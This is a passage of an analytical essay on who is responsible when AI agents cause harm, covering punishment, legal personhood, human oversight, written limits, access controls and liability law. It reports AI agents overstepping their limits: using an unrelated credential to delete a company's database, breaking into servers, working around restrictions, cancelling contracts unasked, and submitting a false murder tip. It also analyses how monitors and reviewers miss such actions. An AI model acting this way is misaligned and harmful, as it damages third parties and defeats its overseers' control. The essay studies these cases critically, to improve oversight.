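Sarma thinks that a language model trained with rewards cannot be responsive to norms, however well it behaves. In Sarma's account, a developer can write down a rule, which forbids a particular output, but a norm, such as not asserting things without adequate evidence, applies to situations that nobody has listed. Sarma also thinks that a real agent will not cross certain boundaries whatever the benefit, and that it needs an alarm separate from its ordinary reasoning to halt it in time. Sarma argues that a pilot stops trusting instruments that contradict one another, while an autopilot carries on calculating.

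The reruns partly fit this account. Mythos 5 behaved as though the limits on its task were one consideration among several and mattered less as the work went on. A system that treated those limits as binding would not need reminding every few steps.

The argument is still too strong, because it rests on the single score used in training, and a system need not calculate that score once training is over. Natural selection also favours a single outcome, leaving more descendants, yet it produced people who will not torture a child for any reward. How a mechanism was selected therefore does not settle how it works. Sarma allows that human thinking is more than optimisation, but showing that a trained model's thinking is only optimisation would require examining trained models.

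The aviation example is unhelpful too, because even a reliable ability to stop does not show that a system understands why it should. Real autopilots disconnect when their readings disagree, as one did on Air France Flight 447 in 2009 when ice blocked the plane's speed sensors. The autopilot's engineers had designed it to disconnect under that fault condition, and nobody would praise it for stopping.

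### Caring about blame

*Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* argues that it is irrational to praise or punish something that isn't conscious, because praise and punishment are responses to beings that can feel pride and shame. According to a related argument, a system that has never felt pain cannot understand why inflicting it is wrong, and could rank "avoid causing pain" first in a list of values without valuing anything.

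People born unable to feel physical pain still know that it is wrong to hit someone. But they have been afraid, lonely and disappointed, so their case shows only that moral understanding does not require physical pain. Nobody has shown that a being could have moral understanding without any kind of suffering.

Other writers are more open to punishing machines. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* considers future robots that form and revise their own beliefs and values. If punishment is meant only to improve behaviour, a developer can already do something similar by retraining a model. But someone who wants wrongdoers to get what they deserve will find retraining a poor substitute.

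It would also be hard to decide what to punish, because an AI system may not persist after the act as a person does. The run of Mythos 5 that published the software ended when its session timed out, and the copies that later answered Anthropic's questions had not published it. Withdrawing the model would affect every copy, nearly all of which had attacked no one. An agent with a name and a long memory seems a more natural target, but the agent that attacked Shambaugh switched between models from several companies.

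Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, predicts that as robots cause more harm, people will look for a culprit to punish among the robots and their makers. He cites evidence that people readily see agents behind events, punish wrongdoers even when doing so leaves the punishers worse off, and match punishments to what the wrongdoer deserves. But the robots lack the moral capacities needed to deserve punishment. Their makers will seldom have intended the harm, been recklessly indifferent to it or been grossly negligent, and Danaher thinks ordinary carelessness does not justify retribution. The result is a retribution gap, in which many people want someone punished but nobody deserves it.

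After a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at another company's self-driving vans and slashed their tyres. The experiments in which people blamed an AI for hacking banks also suggest that people direct blame at AI systems themselves.

Danaher's prediction about the public is more convincing than his assumption about the makers. Some developers and operators will turn out to have been grossly negligent, and they can be punished. The public's desire to punish may also change. In 1386 the authorities at Falaise in Normandy hanged a sow for killing a child, but people long ago stopped expecting courts to punish animals. Where everyone took proper care, though, the victims may have nobody to be angry with, and a prosecutor or a crowd may pick someone convenient to punish.

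### Legal personhood

Companies can own property, sign contracts and be sued, although nobody thinks they have feelings. So a legislature could make AI agents legal persons without deciding whether they deserve blame. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* argues for doing this selectively. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, so that an agent might be subject to sanctions without being able to vote.

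Maritime law offers one precedent for holding an AI system itself responsible. A claimant can sue a ship, and a court can seize and sell it if the owners never appear. The rule developed because owners were often abroad or hidden behind other companies. Similarly, an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers could keep running after its owner is gone, and a court might then seize its money or shut down its software. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 for a different reason, to recognise its importance to local Māori, who regard it as an ancestor.

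The argument for making AI agents subject to sanctions is strongest when no owner can be found. Sanctions on the agent would have added little in the village hall case, where everyone knows whose agent it was. The comparison with ships also depends on the ship being worth something. An agent may have no money, and its software may exist in thousands of copies, so seizing one copy would be no loss to anyone.

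In *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned that people could use electronic persons to shield themselves from liability, and that anyone an electronic person wronged might have no effective way to hold it to account. A company could assign its riskiest work to a legally separate agent that owned nothing. Pope Leo XIV raised a broader concern in October 2026, when he told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to the Catholic World News report *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*.

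Bryson and the defenders of pragmatic personhood both think that a society chooses whether to treat AI systems as persons, and that no fact about the systems determines the choice. They disagree about the likely consequences. A law that let claimants sue an agent as well as its owner would answer much of Bryson's objection, but one that let them sue only the agent would confirm it.

### Whether blaming the system lets others off

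Blaming an AI system need not reduce anyone else's blame, as in the case of the village hall's three failed safeguards. People who fear that it would are assuming that there is a fixed amount of responsibility to share out. Compensation does work that way, because once one party has fully repaid a victim, the victim cannot collect for the same loss from another.

Chockler and Halpern's measure gives the same result for the incident with Mythos 5. The incident would not have happened if the internet connection had been closed or if the model had stopped, so each failure scores 1 and neither score reduces the other. The jurors who moved some of an AI's share of fault to a user or a victim were dividing a fixed total, as researchers had asked them to.

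Companies may still use talk of a model's guilt to distract from their own, as Timaite and Castelle suspect. But finding fault with a model can also make its developer look worse. In July, Anthropic could treat the incidents mainly as a misunderstanding with the firm that built the tests, though it approached the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". In September, it concluded that the models had behaved recklessly, and so it also had to explain how it had trained them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still attributed the problem more to how companies commission and run such tests than to the models, though the companies and the models could both be at fault.

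Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One included exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible and not trying to get around the obstacle. The other left them out, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic chose that version, but now says that removing the exercises was a mistake and probably helped make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned.

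## Limiting the mandate and supervising the agent

The treasurer of a village hall cannot retrain a model that keeps overstepping its limits, as Anthropic can. She can only decide what to ask her agent to do, what to let it use and how closely to watch it. Diplomats were already asking whether choices like these leave a person in control of autonomous weapons.

In that debate the campaign group Article 36 argued that humans, not computers, should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force. Many governments supported "meaningful human control" before anyone had a detailed account of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They thought that having a person "in the loop" was not enough. Someone whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on is in the loop, but has nothing to base a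 decision on. Someone else may have real power over a machine without understanding what it can do.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions for meaningful human control. The tracking condition is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The tracing condition is that people can trace what the system does back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. *Meaningful human control* (2021) adds that this person needs a proper moral and technical understanding of the system and its possible effects. Neither condition requires a person to choose every action, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think very autonomous systems can meet both.

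### The two tests at the village hall

A system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. An agent told to pay a £420 electricity bill on Friday tracks very few reasons by itself, and would pay even if the electricity company had sent the wrong bill. But the test applies to the person and the agent together. The treasurer read the bill before telling the agent to pay it, and would have given a different instruction if she had found a mistake.

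When she tells the agent to cut running costs, it has to respond to many more reasons on its own. It responded to the reason for saving money, but it did not track the reason for having insurance, since it would presumably have cancelled the policy whether the hall held a dance every week or stood empty all year.

The broad instruction also makes the tracing condition harder to meet, because that condition requires one person to understand both how the model behaves and what its actions could lead to. The developer may know that the model treats insurance like any other expense, but has never heard of the hall. The treasurer knows who uses the hall and what would happen if one of them fell, but doesn't know how the model treats insurance. A plain warning that the agent may end contracts without asking might have been enough to give her the understanding of the model that she lacked.

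Baum and colleagues follow Herman Veluwenkamp in thinking that the agent should track the reasons people ought to act on, which may differ from the ones that motivate them. If the treasurer cared only about money, an agent that cancelled the insurance would be tracking her actual reasons but would still fail the test.

### Oversight before the agent acts

Baum and colleagues' account, from September 2026, starts from a difficulty with supervising an agent that takes many small actions. In their example of the head of the research group and her inbox, the agent declines several meetings in one week, each for a good reason, such as a clash with an earlier commitment. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals go to the students she supervises. She would have objected to this pattern, even though she might have approved each refusal.

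Checking every reply would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and an occasional summary would reveal the problem only after the students had gone without supervision. Baum and colleagues think any oversight that only reacts to an agent's actions forces this choice between checking too much and finding out too late, so they propose adding "anticipatory oversight". Before the agent starts, its user writes down what it is for, what it may and may not do, what it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back to her. Afterwards she reads the record of what it did and revises the document. In this case she would add that supervising students comes before talking to journalists, which a human assistant would probably have learned from working in the department.

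The document has no effect unless something makes the agent follow it. Baum and colleagues therefore require systems that can represent reasons and exceptions as well as flat rules, keep records that a person can read, and act on revisions promptly. If a high-risk system cannot meet these requirements, they think organisations should delay using it.

They also think the head of the group owes an explanation for any harm that her role required her to guard against, even if she took every reasonable precaution and could not have foreseen it. They call this strict moral answerability. She is answerable because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions, whether or not they worked. This gives the neglected students someone to ask for an explanation, but it leaves open whether she deserves blame, the question that worried Matthias.

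Baum and colleagues admit that the procedure could produce documents and reviews that change nothing, and that it demands a lot of one person's attention. It also relies on correcting mistakes after they happen, so it suits small, repeated harms like the declined meetings. The treasurer's agent, by contrast, caused harm by cancelling a single policy. Reading the record afterwards would have helped her only if she had done so before January, and some mistakes leave no time for correction before the harm occurs.

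### Written limits

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, limits such work to an agreed "scope of autonomy". The agent and the user should settle which sub-goals it may pursue, what side effects and spending are acceptable, when it must stop to ask, and when the work ends unless the user renews it. A scope for the village hall might let the agent compare suppliers and draft letters until the end of March, provided it asked before ending any contract. If the agent kept to those terms, the hall would still have its insurance. The agent would also stop at the end of March even if the treasurer had resigned and forgotten about it.

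The person writing an agent's scope still has to think of the right things to include. As the gardening club's secretary found, a list of permitted actions works better than a list of forbidden ones when an agent discovers options its user never considered. But a list of permitted actions can be too narrow, since an agent allowed to book only the library can do nothing useful when the library closes for repairs. Neither list restrains an agent that disregards it, as many of the agents working on ExploitGym did.

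In September 2026 Microsoft AI published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the draft runs to 37 pages and that Microsoft intends it to guide models from 2027. Microsoft had not yet used it in training, so there is no evidence of how well models follow it.

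The rule about failing targets the right problem, since many of the agents in these incidents kept going after the permitted methods had run out. But a model has to recognise a rule before it can refuse to work around it. A closed library is only an obstacle, whereas the gym's limit on advance bookings was a rule that Andrew Bird's agent should have respected. The rule against cancelling a stranger's place was harder to recognise because nobody had written it down.

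### Relying on judgement

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to describe the character and values the company wants Claude to have, relies more on judgement. It contains a few absolute prohibitions but generally favours good values and practical sense over strict rules, on the grounds that rules fail in situations their writers did not foresee. The gym's waiting list was such a situation, and a model that cared about the other customers would have left the stranger alone without being told to.

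For long tasks, the constitution also tells Claude to take special care with destructive actions, because the moment before one is usually the best time to stop and ask. It says that reporting a task as impossible is much better than bypassing a safeguard, and it warns Claude against concluding too readily that a situation is unreal. Claude Mythos 5 drew that conclusion when it published malicious software on the real internet, which shows that a company can write appropriate advice and still fail to train a model to follow it reliably.

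Judgement is also harder to check than a rule. An administrator can test whether an agent sends emails without permission, but not whether it will recognise every email it ought not to send. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in October that alignment training alone is not sufficient, at least in the short term. Judgement is a poor choice as the only control, but it is still worth having because none of the other controls can deal with a situation nobody thought of.

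### What the agent can reach

Limits on access work even when the agent's judgement fails. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 inside the programming tool Cursor. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, it was doing routine work in a test environment when it hit a problem with its login details. It found a credential that the company had created for a different purpose and used it to delete the storage volume that held the real customer data, which took about nine seconds. The hosting company, Railway, kept the volume's backups in the same place, but it later recovered the data.

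The agent had instructions not to do anything destructive without being asked. When Crane questioned it afterwards, it listed the rules it had broken. That list did little to help the rental businesses that could not find their customers' bookings that weekend.

The credential allowed far more than the job PocketOS had made it for, and Crane said he had not known this. If it had only allowed that job, the same agent with the same bad judgement could not have deleted anything. Separate backups would have made the mistake much less serious, and a delay before permanent deletion would have given somebody time to notice. None of these precautions requires predicting why an agent might delete a database.

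Access limits fail when people don't know what they have granted, as at PocketOS. They also fail when an agent needs the same access to do its job that it could use to do harm. The treasurer's agent needs email to ask insurers for quotations, but it could also cancel a policy with a single email. She could let it draft emails that she sends herself, which turns the access limit into a requirement for approval.

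### Formal and real authority

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explained in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) why the right to approve decisions can give little control over them. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. A company's board may have the right to reject any investment, but if the directors know only what the chief executive tells them, the chief executive in effect chooses the investments.

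In their model, a principal and a subordinate each try to find out which project is best. The principal succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the principal knows the answer, she chooses for herself. If only the subordinate knows, she accepts his recommendation, because doing so is better on average than doing nothing. The subordinate therefore makes the real decision with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If the principal never finds anything out, *E* is 0 and the subordinate decides whenever he has something to recommend, although she still formally approves every decision.

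Suppose the treasurer insists on approving everything her agent does, but reads only one request in ten and understands 80 per cent of those she reads. Then *E* is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If the agent always has a proposal ready, *e* is 1, and the agent has real authority over 92 per cent of the decisions. If she read none of the requests, she would keep only formal authority.

Aghion and Tirole also saw an advantage in leaving subordinates alone. People put more effort into finding good projects when they expect to get their way, so a boss who checks everything may have worse ideas to choose from. An AI agent does not become discouraged when its user rejects its plans, so this reason for leaving it alone largely disappears, and the remaining reason is the time that checking takes.

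### How much a reviewer catches

Suppose the agent takes 500 actions in a month, five of them harmful. The treasurer reviews one action in ten, chosen at random, before it goes ahead, and spots 80 per cent of the harmful ones she sees. On average, she stops 0.4 harmful actions a month and 4.6 go ahead. Each harmful action has a 92 per cent chance of getting past her, so the chance that she stops none of the five is 0.92⁵, or about 66 per cent.

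The table compares this with other ways of reviewing, on the assumption that reviewers take 30 seconds to read an action carefully or three seconds to glance at it, and that they spot only one harmful action in ten when they glance.

| What she reviews | Harmful actions stopped, out of 5 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 50 actions at random, carefully | 0.4 | 25 minutes |
| All 500, at a glance | 0.5 | 25 minutes |
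| The 50 riskiest, carefully, if they include 4 of the 5 harmful ones | 3.2 | 25 minutes |
| 250 at random, carefully | 2 | 2 hours 5 minutes |
| All 500, carefully | 4 | 4 hours 10 minutes |

Choosing what to read makes her about eight times as effective as reading at random for the same 25 minutes. She can choose sensibly without understanding the model, because payments, deletions, cancellations and messages to strangers are more likely to do lasting harm than searches and drafts. But this only catches kinds of harm she has thought of, and she would miss a harmful job made up of harmless-looking steps, like the declined meetings.

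Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approved 93 per cent of its requests for permission. This suggests that people do not read every request, but does not by itself show it. If 1 per cent of requests were harmful, a perfectly careful user would approve 99 per cent. To find out how carefully people read, a researcher would have to include some harmful requests and count how many users approved.

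Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of the same program let it run without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to rely less on approving actions in advance and more on watching and stepping in. This is sensible when they can undo a mistake, as programmers often can with code, but it would not have protected the PocketOS database.

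A company can also have a second AI model review the agent's actions. Anthropic's version, introduced in March 2026, missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. If a reviewer with that error rate checked all 500 of the treasurer's actions, it would stop about four of the five harmful ones and take up none of her time. This estimate is uncertain because the sample is small and came from programming. The treasurer would keep her formal authority, but much of the real authority to stop the agent would pass to a second model that she understands no better than the first.

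### Stopping an agent in time

Someone who has not approved an action beforehand may still be able to interrupt it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it with a stop button or something similar. A stop button would not have helped PocketOS, because nine seconds is hardly long enough for a person to notice that something is wrong.

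Automatic interruption is faster. In August 2026 Anthropic described software that monitors its models during tests for attempts to break out of the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. How much the alert helps depends on how the human responds. Weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI staff traced a security alert to a test and let the test continue.

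### The false tip in Philadelphia

On the evening of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had given the model the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", and one of the pages was about the murder and had a form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny, the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, though the website contained no description. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

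The police website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached an investigator. Anthropic discovered the incident 72 days later, on 28 September. It told the police on 7 October by their account, or 8 October by its own report. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes a police statement that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families and investigators".

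The model's written instructions prohibited it from logging in, creating an account, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. Most people would consider a made-up witness statement in a murder case destructive. The model apparently did not treat it that way, so neither the list nor the model's judgement prevented the tip. The model also had access to randomly chosen live websites, and nobody had to approve what it submitted. The safeguard that worked was the recipients' spam filter, and the later checks took ten weeks to find the tip.

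The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude models ran commands on an outside organisation's server or reached data available only for a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier.

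Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task. The police tip is different, because nothing was blocking the model. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone for a purpose, though it says this view may change. If that is right, Microsoft's rule about failing a task would not have helped, because the model needed to understand that the form went to real detectives.

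Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour. Bot Mutiny adds that new tools blocked all the described cases when Anthropic tested them. This result is less reassuring about new cases, because Anthropic already knew what the tools had to catch. Outsiders know about the tip largely because Anthropic found and reported it. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight laboratory, welcomed the disclosure and said it showed the need for independent verification.

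### Whether to build such agents at all

If all these controls can fail, people could decline to build the agents that need them. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face argue that the more control people give an agent, the greater the risks to people. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code without limits set by a person. They give an example from 1980, when American warning systems wrongly reported a large Soviet missile attack. People averted disaster by checking the alarm against other evidence, which a system with full authority to respond might not have done.

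Stopping short of full autonomy would not affect most of the cases in this field. Andrew Bird could have switched his agent off at any time, and the agent that deleted the PocketOS database was doing a routine job for a programmer. Mitchell and her colleagues' more general argument, that giving an agent more control adds risk, applies to these agents too. It is a reason to ask what each grant of latitude is for, even when the agent is far from the top of any scale of autonomy.

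*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes building a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own. It would develop theories to explain what it observed and answer questions with an estimate of how sure it was. People could use it for research, much as Bostrom imagined using an oracle. They could also use it to check an agent, by having it estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and block the action if that probability was too high. It could review all 500 of the treasurer's actions. Someone would still have to decide what counts as harm and how much risk is too much, and the system could not book a room or pay a bill by itself.

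Latitude can let an agent find solutions its user could not have asked for, as with the closed library. It also gives people who could never afford an assistant something like one, which matters most to those who find forms, phone calls or screens difficult. A general ban on wide latitude would take these benefits away from many people whose agents would never have hurt anyone.

But the person who benefits is often not the one at risk. When Bird gained a place on a waiting list, a stranger lost one. The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh was running an experiment that Shambaugh had not agreed to join. There would be a good case for letting users decide how much latitude to grant their agents if only the users were at risk, but that case is weaker when the agents endanger strangers.

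A narrower limit, covering only actions that nobody can undo, would keep much of the benefit. The treasurer's agent could compare every insurer in the country, work out that the hall was paying too much and draft a letter ending the policy, but she would have to read the letter before it was sent, which would take perhaps a minute. This would not work for an agent that negotiates by telephone or trades shares, because nearly every step commits somebody to something. For those jobs, people have to choose between giving the agent latitude and keeping control, often with more money at stake than a village hall spends on insurance.

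## Who pays when no one is clearly at fault

When controls on an agent fail and someone is hurt, the injured person bears the cost unless someone else pays. Courts can order a party to pay without finding that anyone deserves blame. But the injured person still has to prove certain facts, and which ones depends on the legal rule she relies on.

Suppose the village hall's agent, told to cut running costs, had kept the insurance and cancelled the contract for salting the steps in winter. A visitor slips on the ice, breaks her hip and loses £20,000 in earnings. This is an easier case than the missing insurance policy, because the agent's choice helped cause the injury itself. The visitor has four main ways to claim, though the details vary between countries.

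| Route | What the visitor has to show | Effect of the broad instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone failed to take reasonable care, and this caused a foreseeable kind of injury | Usually makes proof harder |
| Product liability | The agent was defective, and the defect caused her injury | Makes a defect harder to show |
| Strict liability | The harm came from something the law singles out as dangerous | Almost none, once the rule applies |
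| Employer's liability | An employee wrongfully injured her in the course of the job | Makes "in the course of the job" easier to show, but an AI agent is not an employee |

### Negligence

The California Legislature's *AB 316*, an analysis written for lawmakers, restates the state's rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a "want of ordinary care or skill". If the treasurer had told the agent to cancel the salting, her message would be most of the evidence the visitor needed. If the treasurer's instruction was vague, the visitor has to identify a precaution that a reasonable treasurer would have taken, such as telling the agent to ask before ending a contract, and show that it would have kept the steps safe.

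She would face the same task if she sued the company that sold the agent, and the company holds most of the evidence. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that people suing AI makers will probably have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Negligence is hard to show while companies are still working out which precautions are reasonable.

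Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts need not always look inside an AI system to assign liability. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. An agent that pays £4,200 for a £420 electricity bill is a similar case. But an agent that was asked to save money and cancelled the salting made no such obvious error, since the company can argue that cancelling it was a saving and that the treasurer should have mentioned the ice.

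How much freedom the agent had may make no difference to the visitor's claim against the hall itself. The people who run a public building have to keep its steps reasonably safe, no matter who cancelled the contractor. If a committee member unlocked the door that morning and walked past the ice, the visitor's best claim might have little to do with AI.

### Product liability in the European Union

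If the hall were in an EU country, the visitor could also rely on the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). It makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if they took every care. Software counts as a product, even when customers use it over the internet, and its developer counts as a manufacturer. The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under the 1985 directive unless someone substantially modifies them, which a software update can do.

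The visitor would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused an injury. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and nobody yet knows how much safety the public is entitled to expect from an agent told to cut costs. Courts must presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, such as a glass bottle exploding, an example close to Matthias's exploding candle. This presumption helps people harmed by a system doing a bounded task more than people harmed by one doing a broad task.

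However, the European Parliament and Council made proving a defect easier when the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult. The court then presumes a defect if the visitor shows that one is likely, and she does not have to explain how the AI works. The court also presumes a defect if the company withholds relevant evidence that it was required to disclose. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

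Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. Matthias's lift manufacturer therefore could not avoid liability by arguing that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. A long list of warnings does not make a defective product safe either. A manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, although member states may remove this defence for some products. Each published incident makes the defence harder to use, and a company selling agents in 2027 could hardly argue that nobody knew they sometimes take drastic shortcuts.

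The directive is much less useful for other kinds of harm. It compensates only individuals, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property, and lost data that they did not use for work. It would probably not have compensated the victims in the best-known cases, even if every case had happened in Europe. The stranger at Andrew Bird's gym lost a place on a waiting list, PocketOS and Hugging Face are companies, and Scott Shambaugh suffered an attack on his reputation. The missing insurance policy would have been a purely financial loss, which the directive also excludes.

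In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have covered some of these losses. It applied to fault-based claims, including those by companies. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Such claims still depend on each country's law.

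### Strict liability and employers

Anyone who keeps a tiger must pay for the injuries it causes, however good the cage was. If courts treated AI agents the same way, the visitor would not have to prove that there was a missing precaution or a defect, and it would not matter how vague the treasurer had been. The visitor would still have to prove that the agent's action caused her fall. But courts are unlikely to put a program that compares electricity tariffs in the same category as a dangerous animal.

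An employer's liability is strict in a different sense. If the hall had a paid caretaker who carelessly cancelled the salting, the hall would have to pay even if the committee had chosen and supervised him well. Giving the caretaker more latitude would strengthen the visitor's claim against the hall. If he had been told to cut costs as he saw fit, cancelling the contract was plainly part of his job, but if he had been told only to pay the electricity bill, he may have been acting outside it.

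This rule does not cover an AI agent, because the agent is not a legal person and cannot commit a legal wrong for which its employer could be liable. The hall could therefore be in a better legal position because it replaced its caretaker with software, even though the steps were just as icy.

### The defence that the AI did it

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him, wrongly, that he could claim the discount after his trip. He took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia, where Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars.

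California has since barred a version of that defence. Under AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault.

Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". In a Californian version of the visitor's case, the company could not argue that the agent alone had cancelled the salting. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the cancellation, or that the treasurer's instruction was careless. When the bill was before the legislature, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in *AB 316*, warned that unpredictable AI systems may make it hard for courts to apply tests based on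 foreseeability and blameworthiness. AB 316 leaves those tests in place, and the visitor would still have to prove her case.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), takes a similar position. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, Ferguson told a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" He thinks companies describe agents in human terms partly to shield themselves from liability. He opposes new laws for now and prefers to enforce existing ones. The FTC has reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR.

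Ferguson is right to look for the people behind an agent, but his example suits a bounded task better than a broad one. The treasurer told her agent to save money but didn't tell it to stop salting the steps. The agent is a tool, so no one can sue it, but that doesn't settle how the treasurer, the company and the developer should split the cost.

The difference matters most where a law requires intent. Zweifel-Keegan also reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, argued in Senate testimony that hacking laws are badly suited to agents. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without permission. OpenAI's instructions told its agents to use only one flaw in one program, so a prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone at the company intended the agents to enter Hugging Face's servers.

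### What the states have asked OpenAI for

State officials have begun by seeking evidence. On 3 August 2026, Iowa announced that it was leading 15 states in demanding answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). In their letter, the state attorneys general (2026) wrote that the company might have broken state and federal laws, including consumer and personal data protection laws, and asked it to preserve all potentially relevant documents and data. They also wanted the company to protect employees who report wrongdoing and to stop the testing until it could show that the testing was safe (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

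A request to preserve documents does not establish that OpenAI broke any law. But negligence cases depend on records, and OpenAI had already erased the agents' early notes to one another when it rebuilt Artifactory before the break-in. Several states have since subpoenaed OpenAI. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August, and California followed in October (Law360, *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*). *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported another on 2 November. Even if these investigations end in penalties, the money may go to the states and not to Hugging Face.

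### The dispute over strict liability

The choice between negligence and strict liability is partly about who pays for harm that still happens when everyone has been careful. Suppose a company could make its agent ask before ending any contract. This would cost 3p a job and cut the chance of serious harm from 1 in 1,000 jobs to 1 in 5,000. If the harm costs £500 on average, the expected loss falls from 50p a job to 10p.

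A company that leaves this precaution out is negligent by the usual economic test, because spending 3p would have prevented 40p of harm. A company that includes it is not negligent, so the victims bear the remaining 10p. Under strict liability the company pays the 10p, which gives it a reason to look for further precautions that no court has thought of, and to stop selling the agent for jobs that are not worth the risk. This argument for strict liability is stronger for broad agents than for bounded ones, because the more courses of action an agent can take, the more harm is likely to remain after the company has taken every precaution it knows.

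Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Courts generally reserve strict liability for uncommon activities that are highly dangerous even when done carefully, such as blasting. Driving kills many people, but courts still ask whether the driver was careless. Using an agent to book rooms and pay bills seems more like driving than blasting. Calo also thinks negligence law can push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

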